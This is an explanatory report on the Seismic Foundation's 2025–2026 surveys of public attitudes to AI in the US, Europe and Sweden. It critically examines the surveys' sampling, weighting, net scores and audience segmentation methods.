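# The Seismic Foundation's research on public attitudes to AI and AI risk

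## The Seismic Foundation and how its surveys were carried out

The Seismic Foundation is a US non-profit organisation that uses media and opinion research to raise public concern about artificial intelligence (AI). For *On the Razor's Edge*, published in July 2025, it surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It then tested campaign messages in the United States in October 2025 and ran a survey in Sweden in March 2026. The results provide evidence about public attitudes to AI, but Seismic wanted them for a campaign, and that purpose shaped both the questions and the analysis.

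Sander Volten founded the Seismic Foundation and is its chief executive. Volten came from advertising and spent years at the international agency 180, according to the biography in Women's Forum's *Sander Volten*. The foundation calls itself "a center of marketing excellence" in Idealist's *Seismic Foundation*, a profile on a job site for non-profits. Its stated mission is to make sure that integrating AI into society benefits everyone. It aims to do this by using media to create urgency and "encourage action among key decision-makers and their constituents".

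Public listings reveal little about who funds Seismic's work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors on grants, lists $7,000 from Tallinn to Seismic in its 2026 round, with the Seismic Catalyst Foundation as the receiving charity. That can only be a small part of the budget, since Holdings' directory entry *Seismic Catalyst Foundation* lists the charity's revenue as $5.2 million. The entry dates its tax-exempt status to August 2025. Civic Intelligence's directory entry, also titled *Seismic Catalyst Foundation*, gives a net margin of 47% for 2025, which means the charity spent a little over half of its revenue. Neither entry names the donors.

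*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), explains the reasoning behind the research. The four authors write as campaigners; two work at Seismic, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Their argument centres on salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. Salience differs from worry, since someone may tell an interviewer that AI is frightening and still rank it well below war, crime and prices.

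Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions settle policy on issues with low salience, and they expect this to mean fast AI development with few restraints in the United States. A group that wants regulation therefore has to raise salience first, but it does not have to win over everybody. The researchers want to mobilise "at least some groups of the public", so they looked for segments (groups of respondents who answered a set of attitude questions similarly) that would respond to messages about AI risk and then act, for example by signing a petition or joining a protest. They also wanted to know which themes would move those people. Seismic calls the five segments it judged closest to civic action the "AI publics", and Volten compared them to places in a forest "where it's tinder-dry".

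### The three surveys

The five-country survey came first and supplied the segments. In the message test, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI risk. For the Swedish survey, Seismic worked with the think tank Futurion, which published the results in June 2026 as *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse"). Futurion repeated questions from 2025 to compare the Swedish answers with the earlier ones.

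| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Weighting variables | Method described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-country survey | June 2025 | about 2,000 in each country | not listed in the preprint | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| Message test | 20–21 October 2025 | 1,063 in the US | gender, age, region, education, 2024 presidential vote | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| Swedish survey | 12–20 March 2026 | 2,013 in Sweden | sex, age, region, education, past vote, Swedish or foreign background | Futurion |

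Figures from the five-country survey appear in the full report and three shorter documents. The comparison of women with men, and the French and American views on whether a romance with an AI counts as infidelity, come from the Seismic Foundation's press release. The low ranking of AI among public problems and the description of the segments come from the preprint. Futurion's report adds five-country averages for comparison with Sweden, such as the ranks of mental health and unemployment. The documents mostly agree where they overlap, but the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI is 67% in the press release and 69% in Trippenbach and colleagues, a small difference that nobody explains.

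### From panel to percentage

The respondents in the message test and the Swedish survey were members of opt-in online panels, which are lists of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. Seismic or its partner recruited them through a panel aggregator, a firm that sells access to several panels at once. The message test drew on five panel providers, but neither the preprint nor the Swedish report names the aggregator. Trippenbach and colleagues say only that the five-country survey sampled about 2,000 people per country "representatively" and applied sample weights, and they refer readers to the full report for the rest. Seismic probably used the same procedure for that survey, since the descriptions of the two later surveys are almost identical.

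The pollster then sets demographic quotas. If women make up 51% of a country's adults, the pollster reserves 1,020 of 2,000 places for women and turns further women away once those places are full. Quotas make each group's share of the sample roughly right, but they don't make the women who fill the places a random sample of all women.

After fieldwork the pollster repairs the remaining mismatches by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 30% of a country's adults have a degree and 70% do not, but a sample of 1,000 people contains 500 of each. A person's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

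- graduates: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6
- non-graduates: 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4

Suppose 40% of the graduates in the sample and 60% of the non-graduates worry about AI. The raw figure is 50%, and the weighted figure is 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 60% = 54%.

With six variables, as in Sweden, the pollster has to match all of them together. The usual technique adjusts the weights for one variable at a time and repeats the cycle until every total matches. Futurion does not state which technique it used. Weighting by past vote helps correct for a panel that leans towards one party. Weighting also makes the results less precise. In the example, 1,000 interviews with unequal weights provide about as much information as 860 equally weighted ones.

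A more serious problem is that weighting works only if the non-graduates who answered resemble those who did not. Suppose the non-graduates on the panel are keener on technology than the rest, and the true share of worried non-graduates is 70%. The correct national figure is then 61%, but weighting still gives 54%. This is a real concern for a survey about AI, because everybody on a web panel is at ease online and none of the six Swedish variables measures how comfortable a person is with technology.

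Seismic also held focus groups, in which a moderator leads a few people through a discussion. Trippenbach and colleagues quote participants from Florida and Illinois but do not say how many groups there were. These discussions help researchers learn which words people use and how they connect AI with other grievances, but they cannot show how common a view is.

### Salience and net scores

To measure salience, Futurion showed Swedes a list of 19 issues and asked how big a problem each one is today, from "very big" to "no problem at all". According to Futurion, Seismic had asked the same question in the five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the respondents as "unprompted" when they rank AI low. This is a loose use of the word, since "the use of artificial intelligence" was on the list. An unprompted question would normally ask people to name the most important problem themselves,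 and AI might do even worse there. The rank also depends on how the list divides up the issues. If "crime and violence" were split into two items, AI could drop a place without anybody changing their mind.

A second question asked whether AI will make each of these problems better or worse in five years. Futurion reports the answers as a net score, which is the share who expect AI to improve something minus the share who expect AI to make it worse. If 20% expect improvement and 50% expect deterioration, the net score is −30. The score is useful for ranking issues, but it doesn't show how many people expect neither. A score of zero can mean that 5% expect improvement and 5% expect deterioration, or that the whole country is evenly split between the two. Futurion reads a near-zero score for AI's effect on minorities as a sign of uncertainty, which may well be right, but the two underlying shares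 are needed to confirm it.

### One average for five countries

Many of the headline figures pool all five countries, and pooled figures can mislead if they don't account for differences in population. For example, imagine two invented countries: Northland has 80 million adults, 30% of whom worry about AI, and Southland has 20 million, 60% of whom do. A pollster interviews 2,000 adults in each and finds 600 worried Northlanders and 1,200 worried Southlanders, which is 45% of the combined sample. But across both countries, 24 million Northlanders and 12 million Southlanders worry, which is 36% of the 100 million adults.

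Both numbers are correct. In general, with p for the share in each country and N for its adult population, the pollster can compute

- the average of countries: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅) / 5
- the average of people: (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + … + N₅p₅) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N₅)

and the two coincide only when the countries agree or when their differences happen to cancel out.

Trippenbach and colleagues state that they gave each country equal weight when they sorted respondents into segments, and they list this as a limitation. They do not explain how they pooled the ordinary percentages, but with about 2,000 interviews per country, the countries would count almost equally unless the results were reweighted by population. It is therefore safest to read Seismic's claim that 57% of "the public" worries about jobs as an average of five national figures. On that reading, the United States and Poland each count for about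 a fifth of the result, although the United States has more than half of the five countries' combined population and Poland has about one-sixteenth. Equal weighting matters most where countries disagree, as on the infidelity question, to which 37% of French respondents and 50% of Americans said yes.

### Limits of the design

The margin of error is about two percentage points for a random sample of 2,000 people and about one point for 10,000. These figures assume that every adult had a known chance of selection, but nobody knows the chance that a given person joins an opt-in panel. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct any bias in the panel's membership. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a probability-based panel, whose organisers recruit members by random selection. It has about 1,300 US adults per round, far fewer than Seismic's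 pooled sample, but its margins of error have a firmer basis. The centre also asked the panel its core AI questions twice, in February–March and June–July 2026, so it can measure change.

Seismic cannot measure changes in public opinion with a single survey round, and some statements about its surveys go beyond the data. Its press release said that the public "is beginning to question" the idea that AI is a net positive, and Futurion's foreword credits the 2025 study with showing growing worry. Showing growth would require an earlier survey that asked the same question. The release also forecasts that one scandal could trigger a sharp swing in opinion, which a snapshot from June 2025 cannot test. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge the problem of timing in one place, where they note that their figures on children and chatbots predate the news of the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who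 had confided in a chatbot. The Swedish survey cannot serve as a second reading because it was conducted in a different country as well as a different year, as Futurion warns when it compares the two.

Question wording is the other large source of doubt. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American opinion on AI. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the percentages varied with the wording. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% gave a positive one. Different wording might have changed Seismic's exact percentages too, but it probably would not have reversed its lopsided results.

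An advocacy group also chooses what to ask. The Seismic Foundation listed among its findings that the public believes large AI labs are "playing God". In the Swedish survey, at least, that phrase came from the questionnaire, which asked respondents how far they agreed that the labs are playing God in trying to create superintelligence. People tend to agree with statements pollsters show them, whatever the content. Agreeing with any of Futurion's four statements about control and risk meant siding against AI. The questions about developers were more balanced and included a statement that the labs' interests match those of society.

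The surveys still have value. Comparisons between groups who answered the same question in the same survey and the same week are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because a bias that affects both groups similarly largely cancels out. A campaign group also has a reason to want unbiased data, since it would waste money by choosing the wrong audience and the wrong theme. That incentive is strong for the segments and the message test, which Seismic meant to use itself, but weaker for the headline figures in a press release.

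## What people said about AI in 2025 and 2026

Respondents in the five-country survey put AI near the bottom of a list of social problems, but expected it to make most of the others worse. Trippenbach and colleagues report that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Futurion reports that unemployment came 16th in those countries, so if the list had 19 items, as it did in Sweden, AI came 17th or lower.

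The two results are compatible because the questions differ. One was about how big a problem each issue is today, and the other was about what AI will do to it over the next five years. Unemployment ranked low as a present problem in June 2025, when the American rate was close to 4%, yet 57% worried that AI would cause mass unemployment later. People can also see AI as a cause of problems without counting it as a problem itself. For example, someone who fears fraud will probably rate crime as the big problem, even if they expect fraudsters to use chatbots.

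Trippenbach and colleagues think people see AI as one of a set of social and economic pressures that make life less stable, and that those who feel the system has failed them distrust AI as part of that system. As evidence, they note that poorer respondents worry more about AI and that poorer people also trust institutions less. These facts fit the theory but don't show that distrust causes the worry. A simpler explanation is that people who rarely think about AI will still give an opinion when asked about it issue by issue in a questionnaire.

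### How a score can be negative when few expect harm

The claim that AI will worsen almost everything rests on net scores, which leave out people who expect no change. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports all the answers to a similar question. Of 5,023 American adults, 50% said AI will worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships and 5% said AI will improve it. A quarter expected no difference, and most of the rest were unsure. The net score of −45 (5 − 50) looks overwhelming, although half of the sample did not predict harm.

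The ambiguity is greater for scores closer to zero. With a net score of −20, the share who expect AI to make an issue worse could be anywhere from 20%, if nobody expects an improvement, to 60%, if everyone else does. A negative score therefore means that pessimists outnumber optimists, but not necessarily that they are a majority.

The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*, a blog post about the five-country survey, states that 20% believe unemployment will get worse, 19% believe misinformation will and 15% believe war and terrorism will. These are probably net scores of −20, −19 and −15 misread as percentages of respondents. It would be odd if only 20% expected AI to worsen unemployment, since 57% of the same respondents worried about AI causing mass unemployment.

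### Worry, hope and trust in the five countries

The Seismic Foundation put relationships at the top of its findings. In its survey of 10,000 people, 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships, compared with 57% for mass unemployment. That difference is larger than random error would usually produce in a sample of this size, but the wording could easily account for it. Mass unemployment is an economic disaster, while "replacing human relationships" might mean anything from a lonely neighbour using a chatbot to the end of marriage. If the question had asked about some people losing their jobs, the order might have been reversed. The finding that a majority worry about both is safer than the ranking.

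The public split almost evenly on whether AI makes them hopeful about humanity's future. Futurion reports that across the five countries, 31% said they were hopeful, 30% were neutral and 31% were not hopeful. Seismic's press release called the last group "fearful", which goes beyond the question, since a person can lack hope about AI without being afraid of it. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that 31% are confident AI will benefit humanity. If this figure comes from the same question, they have changed its meaning too.

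Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42% believed AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they do. People who wanted more AI regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by 3 to 1.

Among parents, 52% would worry if their child formed a friendship with an AI, and 67% or 69%, depending on the document, would worry about a romance. The Digital Speaker adds that only 15% of parents would intervene. The blog's handling of the net scores is a reason to treat that figure with caution, but if it is right, many more parents would worry than would act.

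Trippenbach and colleagues found that 60% of students feared they would struggle to find a job in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future. Only 41% said their school or university had helped them understand AI's role in their careers.

### Are women "2.2 times more concerned"?

Seismic's press release also said that women are "2.2 times more concerned about AI than men", without explaining the calculation. Trippenbach and colleagues later wrote only that women were "substantially more concerned".

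The most natural reading is that the share of women who worry is 2.2 times the share of men. That is hard to believe. If 57% of all adults worry about mass unemployment and there are as many women as men, a ratio of 2.2 means that about 78% of women and 36% of men worry. Other surveys find much smaller gaps. UMBC Institute of Politics' *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 67% of women and 50% of men in a poll of Maryland residents were very concerned about AI and automation replacing jobs, a ratio of 1.3. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* describes an academic study that asked whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Women gave an average rating of 4.87 and men 4.38, a difference of 11%.

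A ratio of net scores could produce 2.2 much more easily. Here is an invented example:

| | AI will make it better | AI will make it worse | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 35% | −5 |
| Women | 27% | 38% | −11 |

Dividing the women's score of −11 by the men's score of −5 gives 2.2, although the share of women who expect harm is only three points higher than the share of men who do. The ratio also depends heavily on how close the men's score is to zero. If the scores were −1 for men and −7 for women, the gap would still be six points, but the ratio would be 7.

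The Swedish survey shows how much such ratios vary by issue. Futurion reports net scores on disinformation of −36 for women and −25 for men, a ratio of about 1.4. On unemployment, both sexes score roughly −30, so the ratio is about 1. On climate change, men score +8 and women −10, so a ratio would not be meaningful.

Seismic may have used net scores or another measure, such as the share who chose the most extreme answer. Until the calculation is known, the figure can't be relied on as a comparison of how many women and men worry. Women are clearly more negative about AI than men, though this may be as much because they are less optimistic as because they are more worried. In a California survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 41% of men but only 25% of women thought AI would support them as informed voters and citizens, and women answered "don't know" more often on nearly all the questions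 about the economy and work.

### The optimism about biosecurity

People in the five countries expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. This alarmed one early reader of the results, because experts warn that AI could help someone engineer a pandemic. The reader was also puzzled that high earners were especially hopeful, having expected them to be more exposed to these warnings.

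Another reader replied that the item combines two different things. Specialists in AI risk have in mind the danger of new, deliberately made pathogens, while most respondents probably thought of help with the next Covid-19. On this view, the optimism is mostly about medicine, where people also expected AI to help.

The reply is convincing, and the Swedish results partly support it. The Swedish item refers to "protection against biological threats and pandemics", which suggests vaccines more than weapons. High earners in Sweden gave it a net score of +19, close to their +22 for healthcare, which would be consistent with seeing the two as much the same subject. The Swedish questionnaire also lists AI creating new viruses and AI creating new biological weapons as separate risks. Comparing the answers to those items with the answers on protection would better test whether the public has missed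 the warnings.

### Sweden in March 2026

Swedes were gloomier than the five-country average on most comparable measures. The table compares Futurion's results with those of Seismic and of Trippenbach and colleagues.

| | Five countries, June 2025 | Sweden, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes them hopeful about humanity's future | 31% yes, 31% no | 25% yes, 39% no |
| Rank of AI among social problems | near the bottom | 15th of 19 |
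| Worried about AI causing mass unemployment | 57% | 57% |
| Believe developers share or serve the public's interests | 33% yes, 42% no | 23% yes, 38% no |
| More regulation against satisfied with current rules | 3 to 1 | 51% to 10%, or 5 to 1 |
| Students whose school helped them understand AI's role | 41% | 29% |

Whether Swedes look more negative than people in the five countries depends on the question, as two rows of the table show. Fewer Swedes trusted developers, but fewer distrusted them as well, and the two surveys worded the question differently. Worry about mass unemployment was the same in both surveys, even though Futurion describes the expectation that AI will worsen unemployment as more widespread in Sweden than in the five countries.

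Swedes worried most about scam bots and sexualised deepfakes (AI-made images) of children, at 72% each. Automated decisions in warfare followed at 69%, then deepfakes of politicians and AI making political decisions at 68% each. A majority worried about 16 of the 18 risks listed. The high figures for fraud and child abuse are unsurprising, since even keen users of AI can worry about both.

Many people also agreed with strong statements against AI, though such figures are inflated because people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Three in four said AI should never make decisions without human oversight, 57% said development is moving too fast for society to adapt safely, and 44% wanted to stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Questions about personal decisions avoid part of this problem, because saying yes meant accepting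 AI. Only 8–11% said yes to scenarios such as having surgery based only on an AI diagnosis or letting an AI manage their finances.

Income divided Swedes more than sex did on some personal questions. Futurion compared households earning up to 200,000 kronor a year before tax with those earning more than 700,000:

| AI's effect in five years, net score | Lowest income | Highest income |
|---|---|---|
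| My children's lives | −11 | +17 |
| The world | −17 | +9 |
| Privacy and surveillance | −22 | −3 |
| The economy and inflation | −13 | +2 |
| Unemployment | about −30 | about −30 |

The lowest income bracket is very low for a household and probably includes many students and people who live alone, so age and family situation may explain part of the gap. Futurion suggests that richer parents trust their children to have the right education for AI, which is plausible but untested.

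Swedes also worried more about jobs in general than about their own. Only 29% of workers expected AI to automate their role to a large or very large extent, and nearly half expected little or no effect. These views can both be right, although Futurion calls them a paradox. If a fifth of workers lost their jobs, Sweden would have mass unemployment even though four in five workers had been right to think their jobs were safe.

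In two other places Futurion's summary goes further than its data. It says worry is clearest among the young, citing the six in ten students who were scared by the future of working life. But Futurion asked only students about this, so their answers can't be compared with those of older people. The summary also lists as a main finding that older Swedes want companies held liable while the young want security during the transition "instead". But making AI companies liable for harm was also the most popular measure among 18–24-year-olds, with 47% in favour, compared with 68% of those over 65. Among the same young group, 43% wanted an emergency "kill switch" and only 34% wanted better unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI.

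The headline that Swedes grow more certain as they look further ahead has a similar weakness. The share who were unsure how AI would affect them fell from 40% for the next one to two years to 22% for 20 years or more, the reverse of the five-country pattern. But at the longer horizon 28% were positive and 27% negative, so the three answers total only 77%. If most of the remaining 23% answered "don't know", Swedes did not become more certain.

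### Country or year?

Some of the contrast between Sweden and the five countries may come from the nine months between the surveys, since opinion can change quickly. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. That 14-point rise in less than a year is larger than the six- and eight-point gaps in hope between Sweden and the five countries. But other measures hardly moved. Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and Roser puts the figure at 52% a year later.

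Comparisons between countries give some reason to suspect that the date of a survey matters. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a poll in nine countries, including Sweden's neighbour Denmark. In a separate global poll covered by GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. If Swedes resemble other western Europeans, they should have been more positive than an average that includes the United States and Britain, but they were more negative. It would help explain this if opinion had generally become more negative between the two surveys, though Sweden may also be an exception. Settling the question would require asking the same questions in Sweden and the five countries at the same time.

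### What independent polls found

Roser's comparison of five American surveys from 2026 included only random samples because opt-in panels, like those used for Seismic's message test and the Swedish survey, can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but 3% did when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. They could seriously distort the estimate that 8–11% of Swedes would let an AI make personal decisions, but they are less likely to create a 60% majority.

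Surveys that used random samples also found the public more negative than positive about AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by over five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

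Some of Seismic's more specific findings also hold in the United States. Quinnipiac University (2025) also found an income gap, with 60% of people in households earning over $200,000 expecting AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 38% of all adults. On regulation, ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports an Annenberg survey in which two in three Americans said the government had done too little to rein in AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

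Pew's 2025 survey is the best check on the claim about relationships, because it took place in the same month as Seismic's. Half of Pew's respondents expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships. Pew also asked those who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words, and the most common concern was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. This is stronger evidence than a percentage from a fixed list, because respondents had to think of the subject themselves. Among adults under 30, 58% expected relationships to suffer, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over.

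Seismic's respondents split evenly on whether AI makes them hopeful, which is a less negative result than any of the American ones. This may be partly because four-fifths of the sample was European, and Europeans may be less negative about AI than Americans. The wording may also have contributed, since the question asked whether AI makes people hopeful, and people who tend to agree with survey questions would come across as optimistic.

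## How respondents were sorted into audience segments

Seismic used statistics to divide its five-country sample into twenty groups of people with similar attitudes, because campaigners can't tell whom to approach from an overall result such as the public's even split on whether AI gives them hope. It then picked the five groups that looked most useful for a campaign.

### From fifteen sliders to a few scales

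The segments are based on fifteen questions that Seismic designed to be polarising. Each question showed two opposed statements, and respondents moved a slider to mark their position between them. This format is better than a list of statements to agree or disagree with, because someone who tends to agree with whatever a pollster says has to choose a side.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that Seismic first standardised the answers, so that every slider had an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. For example, if a slider from 0 to 100 has an average answer of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, an answer of 80 becomes +1. Without this step, the sliders with the most widely spread answers would count most. Seismic then applied the survey weights, giving each country equal importance.

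Many of the answers overlap. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs probably also expects it to widen inequality, so counting both answers in full would count much the same opinion twice. To avoid this, Seismic used principal component analysis (PCA), which condenses correlated answers into a few uncorrelated scales. Each scale is a weighted sum of all fifteen answers. The first scale captures as much of the variation between people as possible, and each later scale captures as much as possible of what remains.

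For example, two sliders might have answers with a correlation of 0.6. The first scale is the sum of the two standardised answers divided by √2, and has a variance of 1.6. The second is their difference divided by √2, and has a variance of 0.4. The first scale accounts for 80% of the total variance of 2, so an analyst who dropped the second would lose little.

The first three scales account for 49% of the variance in Seismic's data. If the fifteen sliders were unrelated, any three scales would account for about 20%, so answers to different sliders are substantially correlated. But the three scales leave about half of the variance unexplained, and the description of the method does not include how many scales Seismic kept for the next step.

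The preprint's formula for a respondent's position on the scales multiplies the person's answers by the square root of their survey weight. That is a normal way to work out the scales themselves, but positions should come from the unweighted answers. Under the formula as written, someone with a weight of 1.4 ends up about 1.5 times as far from the average as someone with a weight of 0.6 who gave identical answers. This may only be a mistake in the write-up. If Seismic did calculate positions this way, some people landed in their segment partly because of their weight.

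### Finding twenty segments

Seismic next fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. With K segments, the model is

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂N(x | μ₂, Σ₂) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, Σ_K)

where

- x is a position on the PCA scales, and p(x) is the density of respondents there
- π is a segment's share of the respondents, and all the shares add up to 1
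- μ is the segment's centre, meaning the average position of its members
- Σ is the segment's covariance matrix, which describes how far its members spread out and in which directions
- N is the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to several dimensions.

Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which segment, so the computer uses a method called expectation maximisation. It starts with a guess at each segment's share, centre and spread, and uses these to calculate each respondent's probability of belonging to each segment. It then recalculates the shares, centres and spreads, weighting each respondent by those probabilities. It repeats both steps until another round barely improves the fit.

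Adding segments improves the fit even when the extra ones mean nothing. To decide where to stop, Seismic used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L is the likelihood of the observed answers under the fitted model, k is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of respondents and log is the natural logarithm. A lower BIC is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises as the model grows more complicated. Seismic chose twenty segments on this basis.

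The BIC penalty for adding a segment depends heavily on the number of scales. With three scales, an extra segment needs ten new quantities: one for its share, three for its centre and six for its spread. For 10,000 respondents, these add about 92 to the BIC. With all fifteen scales, an extra segment needs 136 quantities, which add about 1,250, so it has to improve the fit far more to lower the BIC. Trippenbach and colleagues don't give the BIC for other numbers of segments. Twenty may have had a clearly better BIC than the alternatives, or it may have been the largest number Seismic tried.

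### One label for each person

The model gives each respondent twenty probabilities, and Seismic assigned everyone to the segment with the highest. A simplified case with one scale and two segments shows what this step hides. Suppose segment A has 30% of the public and its centre is at +1, while segment B has 70% and its centre is at −1. Both have a standard deviation of 1. For a respondent at 0.5, the calculation is:

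| | Share | Height of the bell curve at 0.5 | Share × height | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0.3 | 0.352 | 0.106 | 54% |
| Segment B | 0.7 | 0.130 | 0.091 | 46% |

The respondent is much nearer to the centre of A, but B is so much larger that the result is almost a tie. The final label is just "A". If the same person had scored 0.4, it would have been "B".

In this example, about 14% of the whole population gets the wrong label, and 27% of people are placed in segment A instead of the true 30%. Seismic's errors could be larger or smaller, depending on how much its twenty segments overlap, but the preprint does not report how confident the typical assignment was.

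Trippenbach and colleagues preferred this model to k-means, a simpler and very common method that assigns each person to the nearest cluster centre. One reason they give is that a mixture model allows segments of different sizes, shapes and orientations, so it can pick out niche groups that k-means often merges into bigger ones. This is a good reason, especially for a campaign looking for small, unusual audiences.

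The other reason is that k-means treats all the PCA scales as equally important. This seems backwards, because respondents differ most on the first PCA scale, so it already contributes most to the distances that k-means uses. The mixture model gives each segment its own spread in every direction, so stretching or shrinking a scale doesn't change the probabilities. It is therefore the mixture model that gives no extra weight to scales with more variance, unless the analyst drops the minor scales beforehand.

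### The five AI publics

Seismic selected five of the twenty segments because their members were more willing to take civic action and also worried about particular aspects of AI, felt that AI threatened their jobs, or both. These AI publics are therefore targets for a campaign and leave out the rest of the public, including any segments whose members worry a great deal about AI but rarely sign or join anything.

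The Seismic Foundation's press release names the five segments as Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. The preprint describes only the Urbanites and the Guardians, whom it calls "World Guardians", and refers readers to the full report for the others. Neither document describes the Alarmists, Dreamers or Strivers or gives their sizes.

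Seismic extrapolates that there are 20.2 million **Tech-Positive Urbanites** across the five countries. They are more likely than average to be highly educated, and they join protests much more often than other people. Most have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical ones. They are keen users of AI and are more willing than most people to let it manage their finances or mentor their children. But they are very worried about their own work, and are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost all of it. In focus groups, they linked this worry to a wider loss of control, and some talked about exploitation and rich "tech bros".

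Someone who uses AI at work every day can see how much of that work it can do, which helps explain the combination.

**Globalist Guardians** number 31.2 million. They are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive, and they get their news from traditional national and local television. They vote and sign petitions. They feel their own jobs are fairly safe, but they are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. They also worry more than average about climate change, which they expect AI to make worse. 60% say there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any segment.

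Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% of Guardians worry about AI decisions in warfare and 54% about AI decisions in politics, but a surprisingly low 49% worry about AI replacing human relationships. In the whole five-country sample, 60% were concerned about relationships, so the Guardians appear calmer than average on this subject. Differences in question wording may explain the gap. Without the whole sample's average answers to the same questions, it is hard to tell how far the Guardians stand out.

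The five countries have between 450 and 500 million adults, so the Urbanites make up about 4% of them and the Guardians 6–7%. Other segmentations give such shares for each group. Tech Policy Press' *Mapping California's AI Tribes From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* puts "Alarmed Populists", who are older, anxious and politically very engaged, at 19% of the public and "Pragmatic Skeptics" at 14%. The Skeptics worry deeply about jobs, inequality and privacy but are less politically active. Seismic's selection would probably have left them out, although the article describes them as a pivotal swing group. The underlying survey appears to be Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, based on interviews with 1,400 Californians in April and May 2025, including extra interviews with Black, Asian American and tech-savvy adults.

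### Would another survey find the same segments?

A mixture model returns as many segments as the analyst specifies, whether or not the public falls into groups. It can also use several bell curves to fit one group with an irregular shape. Slider answers often pile up at the two ends and in the middle, and fitting that pattern takes extra curves. A model with twenty segments can therefore have a low BIC because twenty curves describe the answers well, even if there aren't twenty kinds of people.

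Analysts usually check whether segments are stable by repeating the procedure and seeing whether the same people keep ending up together. They run it from different starting guesses, since expectation maximisation can settle on a solution that is not the best one, and they fit the model separately to random halves of the sample. Trippenbach and colleagues report no such checks. The Swedish survey was a chance to look for the segments in new data, but Futurion's published comparisons are between sexes, ages and incomes. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the segmentation on a fresh sample.

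An average segment has about 500 respondents, or 100 per country, which gives a margin of error of at least four percentage points overall and ten within a country. Some segments will have scored high on concern or activism partly by chance, and choosing the most promising five out of twenty favours those segments. A new survey would therefore probably find the AI publics somewhat less worried and less active than the original did.

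One alternative is to reuse existing segments. *Britain Talks Climate*, a project of the charity Climate Outreach, sorts the British public into seven segments by core values. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a communications professional, proposes asking people in those segments about AI. These segments may fit opinions on AI less closely than Seismic's, but nobody could have shaped them to suit a campaign about AI.

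Equal country weights affect which segments the model can find. A group that makes up 4% of Americans and exists nowhere else supplies 80 of the 10,000 respondents and represents more than 10 million adults. An equally distinctive 4% of Poles also supplies 80 respondents but represents little over a million adults. The model has the same chance of detecting either group. Equal weighting would suit five separate national campaigns, but it is a poor way to find the largest audiences across the five countries.

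The weights could also distort the population estimates. If Seismic multiplied a segment's average share across the five countries by their combined population, it overestimated segments concentrated in the smaller countries and underestimated those concentrated in the larger ones. The preprint calls the figures of 20.2 and 31.2 million extrapolations but does not give the calculation. A few hundred interviews per segment are too few to support three-digit precision.

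### Could one scandal set off mobilisation?

In July 2025, Volten compared the AI publics to "tinder-dry" parts of a forest and said that one spark, such as a round of layoffs or a data breach, "could set the whole thing ablaze". In the same release, the Seismic Foundation said that a single AI scandal involving children, elections or relationships could cause a surge of public engagement, most likely from one of the five groups.

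The survey is better evidence of who would act on AI than of whether they will. It is reasonable to look for future activists among people who already protest and sign petitions. But Seismic relied on respondents' own reports of their civic activity, which people tend to overstate, and most of that activity presumably concerned other causes. A Guardian who signs climate petitions may take up AI too, or may have no time left for it. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that data on behaviour, such as donations to civic groups or membership of them, would be a stronger basis.

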